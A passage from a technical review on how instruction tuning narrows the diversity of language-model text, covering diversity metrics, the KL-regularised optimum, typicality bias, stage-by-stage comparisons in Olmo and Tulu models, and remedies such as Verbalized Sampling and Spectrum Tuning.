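| Writes ten kinds of text that nobody else writes | 0.90 | 10 | 0% |

The model that mostly writes news has perfect coverage, because coverage requires only one generated text near each human text. The model with ten kinds of useless text has a perfect Vendi score. MTLD could be the same for all four models, since it depends only on the words within each text.

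Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this type in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They distinguished three properties of a collection: how many categories it contains, how evenly the texts are distributed among them, and how different the categories are. They built sets of Wikipedia sentences in which only one of these properties changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, including the Vendi score, and they advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a low score can't show which kind of variety is missing. These tests used single sentences sorted by topic, and the measures might rank differently for long texts sorted by register.

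### Words, grammar and meaning

An earlier benchmark shows how little one kind of variety reveals about another. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters, all now old, on five tasks ranging from translation to stories. They measured three kinds of diversity across each model's outputs:

- Lexical diversity was the share of different items among all the single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences.
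- Syntactic diversity was the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences.
- Semantic diversity was the average distance between sentence embeddings.

Lexical diversity was almost unrelated to syntactic diversity (correlation of 0.13) and semantic diversity (−0.14). In stories, the tuned models had higher lexical diversity than their base versions but lower syntactic and semantic diversity, so measuring words alone would have suggested that tuning made the stories more varied.

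Guo and colleagues also calculated precision and recall for the sentence structures in the stories. More than 99% of the models' sentences had structures within the human range, but those sentences covered only 35% (Llama) to 75% (Qwen) of the human structures. Guo and colleagues give no figure for a second sample of human stories, which would probably miss some structures too.

### Which level and which human texts

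Readers of a claim about diversity should ask whether the researchers counted it within a text, between texts or between registers, and which human texts they used for comparison.

The choice of human texts for comparison can reverse a result. In stories, Guo and colleagues' models were less varied than human writers on all three measures, but in dialogue the models' vocabulary and meanings were more varied. The human dialogues were scripts for people learning English, with deliberately simple words and everyday topics. Compared with recordings of real conversations, the models might have seemed much less varied.

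The Vendi score of a whole collection can stay the same even when registers are missing. Friedman and Dieng prove that if registers have nothing in common, this score is the effective number of registers multiplied by an average of the scores within them. Four equally common registers that each score 5 therefore give 20, as do two equally common registers that each score 10. If people wrote in the four registers and a model wrote in only two of them, the model's text would have the same score despite missing half the registers. With a corpus that has genre labels, such as BE21, a researcher can avoid this problem by calculating the score separately for each genre and comparing it with the score for an equal number of human texts.

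## How training narrows a model's output

Instruction-tuned models often write less varied text than the base models they come from. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The first to become popular was a training method that had not been used on the model being discussed.

### Early reports of mode collapse

A November 2022 forum post comparing variants of GPT-3 popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models. One tuned variant, text-davinci-002, repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to questions that have many possible answers. When asked for a random number, it strongly favoured particular numbers. The post attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

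The author later added a correction, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning rather than RLHF. In supervised tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. People had written some of the examples, and the rest were model answers that raters had given top marks. A model can therefore collapse without reinforcement learning.

The post also described a case that did involve reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers had rewarded a model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. In at least one, the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Seeds from many registers would quickly reveal this repetition, but they could easily miss the repetition in text-davinci-002, because its stock answers differed from prompt to prompt.

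In 2024, Sil Hamilton measured this narrowing in 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) formally defined generative monoculture as a model's texts varying less than the human texts it learned from on some attribute, such as sentiment. They took 742 books from the book-review website Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had five models write up to ten reviews per book. The average sentiment of a book's human reviews ranged from 0 to 1. The averages for the chat version of Llama 2 were mostly above 0.85, so the model usually praised even the books that readers disliked.

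A narrower range isn't always a fault. In the same study, GPT-4's solutions to programming problems used fewer different algorithms than human solutions, but the models' programs were more often correct and efficient.

### Rewarding answers one at a time

A reward model scores each answer separately, and training raises the average score. Suppose three jokes about coffee score 8, 7.9 and 7.9. A model that tells each joke a third of the time averages 7.93, and one that always tells the first joke averages 8. Repeating the joke doesn't lower its score, because the score for one answer doesn't depend on the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards such repetition, called mode collapse, to the objective of raising the average score.

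For factual questions, this narrowing is often what users want. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. But the same training also shapes how the model writes stories, where narrower output is a problem.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to a text y, π(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

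average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that MAUVE uses. The best possible result is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term is fixed, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so that is the maximum.

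How much training narrows a model's output depends heavily on the weight of the penalty. In the table, the original model gives two continuations equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9.

| Penalty weight β | Continuation with reward 1.0 | Continuation with reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option keeps some probability. That is mathematically true, but a continuation with a probability of 0.005% would hardly ever appear in a sample of 500.

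*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards, the optimal distribution is itself concentrated. When a usual and an unusual text earn equal rewards, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so if the original model was a hundred times as likely to produce the usual one, the trained model is too.

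Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In theory, it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### Typicality bias

So far the rewards have depended only on quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text that is familiar and predictable. They model this by adding a term to the true quality of a text:

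r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

If α is positive, texts that the original model finds likely get higher ratings. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

For texts of equal quality, training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. When α equals β, the power is 2. If three continuations start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

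Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, which can affect whole texts quite differently. Suppose the first token of a continuation leads with equal probability to either a stock ending or a group of ten equally likely unusual ones. At temperature 0.5, the stock ending still appears half the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives the stock ending a weight of 0.25, against 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 for the others combined, so it appears 91% of the time. If typicality bias acts on whole texts this way, it most strongly suppresses writing that can go in many directions.

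Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with an uncertainty of 0.07.

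This is good evidence that α is above zero, but equally correct answers may differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing.

The size of the effect on long texts is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the total for the whole text. If raters respond to the average, the power for a text of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 for one token and 1.01 for 500.

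*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more ratings doesn't remove such a bias. It also reports that some models' output varies too much on some datasets, so collapse is not inevitable.

### Sharper registers or a shared style

Typicality bias alone does not make different registers more similar. Suppose that 20% of the sentences in the original model's sermons and 60% of those in its news reports are polished and formal. The table compares the effect of squaring the probabilities with that of a fixed reward that multiplies the odds of a polished sentence by nine in every register.

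| Model | Polished sentences in sermons | Polished sentences in news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Favours whatever is typical | 6% | 69% | 63 points |
| Favours polish everywhere | 69% | 93% | 24 points |

Typicality bias makes each register more uniform and moves the registers further apart. Ju and colleagues found a similar pattern in reading difficulty. A fixed preference for one style instead brings registers closer together, as with ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries. So if a model's sermons start to resemble its news reports, typicality bias alone is a poor explanation, and the raters or the example answers probably favoured a particular style.

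### Comparing the stages of training

Tuning often has three stages: supervised tuning, then training on preferences, often with DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Researchers can find which stage reduces variety by testing a copy of the model saved after each one.

Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems before and after each stage of tuning. They scored the variety among continuations of the same poem on a scale up to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO, roughly halving at each stage. Typicality bias in the preference data can't explain the first drop, because the model had not yet been trained on that data.

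*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) describes a similar comparison for OLMo 2, with ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Its measure of variety is based on how predictable each new answer is given the previous ones. Variety fell after supervised tuning, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning, as the researchers had predicted. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

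The training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries and programs to stories, and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

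| Version | After supervised tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Nearly all of its loss of diversity came when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct was trained on a broader mixture and lost more diversity at the DPO stage.

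The figure of −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's supervised tuning started from the Think model after that model's own supervised tuning. Variety rose during this stage, from 38% to 62% of the base level. More varied examples seem to have restored some of the lost variety, so supervised tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. DPO then removed much of the regained variety.

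The trade-off is clearest in the stories. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while each fully tuned model's were as varied as about 2.6. An automated judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think model's vocabulary became much more varied as its stories became more alike in meaning.

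### Synthetic data and checkable tasks

The two teachers in the Olmo 3 experiment produced synthetic training data, which is text written by models. A model that imitates one or two teachers can only learn the range of writing they produce, and the teachers have usually been tuned themselves.

Even a small amount of tuning text may affect a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarises work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of training stages because it identifies the documents involved. But it explains only one recurring story, and a general loss of range could have many such sources.

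Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also narrow output. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that it often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts. This can happen if the attempts become too similar, since repeating one method adds little chance of success. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the problem to training that reinforces the first successful solution, so that the model stops exploring others.

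The effect on other kinds of writing seems much smaller. RL-Zero, the version of Olmo 3 that had only this training, kept about 100% of the base model's variety in stories. The judge also rated its stories no better than the base model's, as expected, since nothing in the training rewarded good stories. By contrast, the same type of training in Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems.

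### The assistant persona and the chat format

Tuning may also teach a model to write as one character. A base model infers from the preceding text what kind of writer to imitate, such as a preacher, a reporter or a novelist. In nearly every tuning example, that writer is a helpful assistant, so the model may learn to write as the assistant even when the text suggests someone else.

How much a tuned model's output narrows seems to depend heavily on format. G. and Lindsey found that a tuned Llama model gave almost all the probability to one next token at each step of its own chat answers, but spread it much more widely on ordinary web text. Yun and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, reduces variety by itself.

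When the Olmo 3 researchers stopped the Think model from writing out its reasoning before answering, its answers stayed about as uniform on average. Stories became slightly more varied, but the gain was small compared with the variety lost since the base model. The experiment kept the chat format, so it doesn't test Yun and colleagues' finding.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that much of what looks like collapse comes from what people ask models to write. Training text includes novels and forum arguments, while people mostly ask chatbots to explain things. Explanations contain more headings and lists than novels do, so a model could match human explanations perfectly and still use more of both than its training text as a whole. Mahapatra adds that some features reinforce themselves, since one numbered point usually leads to another.

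Mahapatra compared the output of 13 models with samples of training text, using 24 features that included headings, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". The table gives the features' average rate as a multiple of their rate in the training text.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

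None of the four differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't make the divergence worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers are so uneven that the test could easily miss a real effect. The average rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them almost thirteenfold. A single feature can also dominate the average. The tuned OLMo model's average was 104.6, and about 87 of that came from headings, which the model used about 2,100 times as often as the training text did.

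Long seeds largely remove the problem of context, because the model and the human author continue the same text. If a model reads 500 words of a sermon and continues it in the style of an explanation, the mix of requests people send to chatbots does not explain the change in style, though the instruction and chat format around the seed still could.

### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models converge on the same answers. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 of them. For each request, they sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical answers score 1, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

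A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers seemed to form two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

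These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs are answers to different requests. Two people who write about time will share some vocabulary even if their ideas differ.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by taking pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers therefore show some convergence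 beyond what the request itself causes, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

In 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. These answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, so they did not support the claim of two clusters either. The dominance of the river may not be unusual, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

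Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and synthetic text as possible causes of the convergence between models. Sharpening could also make models converge, even if they don't learn from each other's output. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The two models give the same answer 37% of the time. If training raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, they give the same answer 72% of the time.

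### What long seeds can detect

Whether a test with long seeds detects mode collapse depends on the form the collapse takes.

| Form of narrowing | Does a test with long seeds detect it? |
|---|---|
| Sermons, news reports and love stories drift towards one style | Yes, even with one continuation per seed |
| Continuations of the same sermon are all alike | Only with many continuations per seed |
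| Different models continue a sermon in the same way | Only by comparing models on the same seed |
| A model rarely writes a sermon unless it is shown one | No |

A model's repetition can be extreme without being visible in any single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among several options, more than 94% of the calls to a model produced the same option. In some cases the log-probabilities of two options differed by over 14 nats, which makes one more than a million times as likely as the other.

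Training could also narrow a model's output across seeds. A tuned model might match the full human range of registers, yet give much the same ending to a hundred people who asked it to finish the same sermon.

AI Brown could be used to study whether different models write alike, since its models continued the same seeds. A researcher could check whether two models' continuations of a sermon are closer to each other than either is to the human ending. This would not show whether the models' continuations are more alike than different people's would be, because each seed has only one human ending.

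### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

The best available test of whether tuning causes the narrowing is to compare a base model with its tuned version, because both have the same architecture and size and learned from the same text before tuning. The contrast between the two versions of Llama 3.1 on the English seeds is therefore more informative than the poor scores of models whose base versions are not public.

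The prompt is one confounding factor, because only the tuned models in AI Brown received an instruction along with the seed. Running both the base and tuned models with and without the instruction and chat format would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of tuning, although base models may handle the chat format badly.

Base models also make more mistakes than tuned models, which adds variety to their output. The Olmo 3 researchers checked how much of the loss of diversity remained when they compared only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so removing mistakes explained little of the narrowing. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so tuning had mainly removed wrong answers. A sermon can't be marked as correct, but a researcher can set aside incoherent continuations and compare the rest from both models with the human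 endings. If the base model varies more than people do, some narrowing is an improvement.

Sampling settings cause a similar difficulty. The Olmo 3 comparison used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the developers recommend 1 for the base model. Using one temperature treats the models alike, but it doesn't show how varied the base model's output is at the recommended setting.

Recent base models may also have learned from text written by chatbots, which would make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. In Mahapatra's data, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overused "delve into" the most, at about 178 times the rate in the training text sample. The model may have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web, though prompts that call for explanations could also have raised the rate.

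Finally, a difference between a base model and its tuned version doesn't show which part of the tuning caused it. Comparing saved copies from every stage doesn't isolate the cause either, because the method and the data usually change together and each stage starts from the previous stage's model. A cleaner experiment would tune two copies of one base model by the same method and on the same requests, but with answers from two authors for the first copy and two hundred for the second. If the second copy's sermons, news reports and love stories differed more from one another, the range of authors would have to be the cause.

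## Whether seeds, sampling and retraining recover missing variety

A tuned model that writes sermons like news reports may have lost the ability to write a sermon, or it may still be able to write one but not do so by default. A better prompt can fix the problem only in the second case.

Changing the prompt, the seed or the temperature does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. So if one of these changes produces convincing sermons, the model already had the ability to write them. If none does, the model may have lost the ability, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt. Retraining is harder to interpret, because the new training texts may teach the model something it lacked. Convincing sermons after retraining are good evidence of a surviving ability only if the training was short and contained nothing like the texts in the test.

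Nobody seems to have tested how any of these remedies affects coverage of each register. Most of the evidence concerns variety among answers to one prompt.

### Temperature

Milička and colleagues found that temperature had no systematic effect on register scores, while Yang and colleagues found that it had a large effect on coverage. The table gives Yang and colleagues' averages for five tuned models.

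| Task | Coverage at 0.3 | Coverage at 1 | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate at 0.3 | In-boundary rate at 1 | In-boundary rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Word lists | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in design. Yang and colleagues repeated one prompt up to 2,000 times, so all the variety came from random sampling. Suppose a story's first word determines whether it is conventional or unusual, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. About 200 of 2,000 stories would then be unusual at temperature 1, but only about one at temperature 0.3. Milička and colleagues used hundreds of different seeds, which supply variety even at temperature 0, and they measured the average shift rather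 than the spread.

At temperature 1, more of the models' answers fell outside the human range, but for rope uses the share was still only 8%, compared with 10% for people. A few models' answers fell outside the range more often than people's did, including 14% of Ministral 8B's word lists at temperature 1, twice the human rate.

Even at temperature 1, the models reached only 56% to 62% as many human texts as people did. The fan fiction figure may be slightly too low, because the software also discarded the least likely tokens.

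Raising the temperature above 1 doesn't seem to close the gap. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that tuned models' answers remained similar at high temperatures, both in story completion and in freer writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 on stories and found that, for ordinary tuned models, higher temperatures lowered quality and eventually stopped adding variety. A high temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, including nonsensical ones, whereas an unusual but coherent story needs a long series of suitable choices.

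### Longer seeds and more examples

Ghods, Liu and colleagues, in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, argue that models have a "cold-start problem". A short prompt leaves many choices open, and the model tends to make the same ones each time. They argue that a model given the beginning of a human-written story can finish it with as much variety as people do.

They tested this with two sets of Reddit stories, each story 500 to 2,000 words long. For the first set, four tuned models wrote stories from 100 short premises, and up to ten people had also written stories for each premise. For the second, the models read the first half of each of 100 standalone stories and wrote the rest. The table shows how much the stories within each collection varied in grammatical and stylistic features, such as parts of speech and sentence depth.

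| Writer | From a premise | From half a story |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.11 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.98 |

Embeddings gave a similar result. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones when written from a premise, but not when written from half a story. Ghods and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the standalone stories as key points, to remove differences in style, and again found no clear difference between models and people.

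However, the two sets differ in more than the amount of context. For the premises, the embedding comparison measured how similar several stories from the same premise were to each other. For the standalone stories, it compared continuations of 100 different openings, so a model that always ended a given story the same way could still score well on diversity. Ghods and colleagues report that adding a source of randomness to the prompt worked as well as adding human text, which also suggests that much of the variety came from the inputs.

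Ghods and colleagues ran a better test of context by cutting the same stories at 30%, 50% and 70%, and concluded that the length of the seed made little difference. GPT-4o's style variance was 2.51, 2.18 and 3.27, and Llama's was 3.53, 2.40 and 3.87, so there was no steady trend. (The paper lists the wrong changes for Llama because it subtracts Mistral's figures.) Even the shortest seeds contained at least 150 words, so the experiment can't show how much context a model needs before its output becomes more varied.

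All four models also varied more in style than the people they were imitating, which is odd. Short or broken endings may have raised the variance. Ghods and colleagues wrote the paper as a class project, and in an opening note they describe the results as "more indicative of flaws with metrics measuring similarity" than of any general finding. The models did show a narrower range on one measure. About 30% of the human stories had a negative tone, while the models' stories were more often positive, even when the models had read half of a human story. Li and colleagues' experiment with OLMo is stronger evidence because it compared endings from several distinct kinds of fiction. Differences between those sources shrank even after seeds of 90%.

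In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples while keeping the model fixed. They made 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. The table gives the average number of different valid answers for three model families.

| Model | Description only | Three examples | Description and three examples |
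|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |

Given only a description, the base models did badly because fewer than a fifth of their answers were valid. Adding examples largely solved that problem. It also nearly doubled the tuned models' score, so these models could produce more variety than they did by default, but it helped the base models far more.

Tuning therefore seems to weaken a model's ability to adapt to the text in front of it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on tasks such as predicting a person's opinions from their earlier answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. A long seed from a sermon also shows the model whose writing to imitate, so a tuned model may make less use of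 it than a base model would.

Ghods and colleagues used only forum fiction, and Sorensen and colleagues counted different answers to the same task, so neither study covers a range of registers. Nieth and colleagues added examples in several registers, but no tuned model came within the human range.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a stock joke when the user asks for only one. When the user asks for a distribution, the most typical response should resemble the range of jokes the model saw in its original training.

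In one example, the model had to continue "Without a goodbye,". When asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email from Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured with embeddings, as direct requests did. They also asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

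| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well seems to have helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. It is therefore unclear how much the probabilities contribute.

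The poems provide the best evidence that tuned models retain some variety that direct requests don't elicit. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept 23.8% of its base model's variety with direct requests and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The weights were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent loss came from the prompt. The remaining third may be lost, or another prompt might recover it.

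A model that writes five poems in a row also has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. This helps someone who wants several poems to choose from, but it doesn't mean that five people who each ask for one poem will get different poems. Quality also dropped in smaller models, and Zhang and colleagues warn that quality declines if the list is too long. Five continuations of 1,500 words each would be much harder to produce than five jokes.

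Verbalized Sampling was less successful at matching human style in a test with dialogues. Models played people being urged to donate to charity. The method brought their donations closer to those of real people, and with it GPT-4.1 did as well as a smaller model trained on such dialogues. But the models' language was still more complex than the human participants', so more varied content doesn't necessarily correct a model's register. None of the experiments measured coverage across registers.

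### Steering the weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed models' weights directly, without training on any new text. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one creative and one not, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They scored each weight on each set of prompts by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it and adding up the results. They then strengthened the weights that ranked highly for the creative prompts but not for the others.

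Steering had the clearest effect on a test in which models produce unrelated words. Across six tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its output without steering and 15.3% with it. The gains on longer answers were small. The average similarity among a model's answers fell by 2.4% for sentence-length uses of everyday objects and by 5.5% for paragraph-length game-show challenges.

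Part of the difference may come from the measures, since a share of words and a similarity between embeddings are on different scales. Schapiro and colleagues had also chosen the settings that worked best on the word test. Human raters found the steered answers to both longer tasks more original, so steering had some benefit beyond single words, but they rated the object uses less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.13 percentage points. All the tasks measured variety among answers to one prompt, and none tested registers.

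The method adds no new text, so the extra variety must come from what the models had already learned. The small gains on longer answers don't prove that the models lack the rest, because strengthening some weights is a crude way to bring it out.

### Training for coverage

Spectrum Tuning, the training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, teaches a model to match a whole range of human answers. They collected data for more than 90 tasks in which people disagree or many answers are equally good, such as opinion surveys and poems in a given form. Each training example has a description of the task, z, followed by several answers in random order, y₁ to yₙ. The model learns by reducing

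loss = −[ln p(y₁ | z) + ln p(y₂ | z, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | z, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it has to spread its probability over everything people might say. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to predict what kind of answer comes next. If a task has a separate question for each answer, the model's input includes that question too. Only the answers count toward the loss. The researchers leave the description out of a fifth of the examples.

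Suppose 60% of people give one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third. The table shows the average loss on a single answer for three models.

| Model's probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 |

The model that matches people has the lowest loss, and the collapsed model has the highest because it is badly wrong whenever somebody gives a less common answer. Sorensen and colleagues train on the data only once, since repeated passes could make the model memorise particular answers.

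On the 22 tasks with checkable answers, models trained this way produced 36.7 different valid answers when given only a description, about three times as many as ordinary tuned models. When also given three examples, they produced 49.2, slightly more than the base models' 44.2.

However, the models follow instructions less well than ordinary tuned models. More than 60% of the answers they generated from a description were valid, compared with more than 70% for ordinary tuned models. In one set of chat requests, they often ignored requirements such as "In five words" and did no better than base models given example chats. On general ability tests, they performed about as well as base models and usually worse than ordinary tuned ones.

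Sorensen and colleagues normally start from a base model, but they also tried their method on ordinary tuned models. The number of different valid answers rose from 11.7 to 33.4, almost as many as from models trained from base versions. About 39,000 training sequences were therefore enough to reverse most of the narrowing on tasks the researchers had made for the test. This makes a permanent loss of ability unlikely, at least for short answers. The researchers didn't test long texts in different registers, and they suspect their method works best for short outputs.

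Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers can also help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures collision, the average similarity of two independent answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. On three opinion surveys, three of the four small tuned models started with 1.6 to 2.9 times as much collision as people. On programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some gave more varied answers than people. Training on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it.

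The same study proves a limit on how far a model's collision, C(q), can be from the human level, C(p):

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The gap can't exceed the total variation distance between pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence between the pairs. The divergence for two independent answers is twice that for one, so the gap is at most the square root of the divergence for a single answer.

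The limit is much less useful for long texts because divergence adds up over tokens. If a model is off by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 2,000-token sermon is 20 nats and the limit is about 4.5. Collision can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 4.5 guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning on sermons may still work, but someone would have to test it.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes annotation-anchored training, which is meant to prevent the loss of variety rather than repair it. During the original training, each passage follows a short list of tags for features such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to write the tags before the text. During tuning, the training loss excludes the tags, so the model learns to write better answers without learning to choose a narrower range of subjects.

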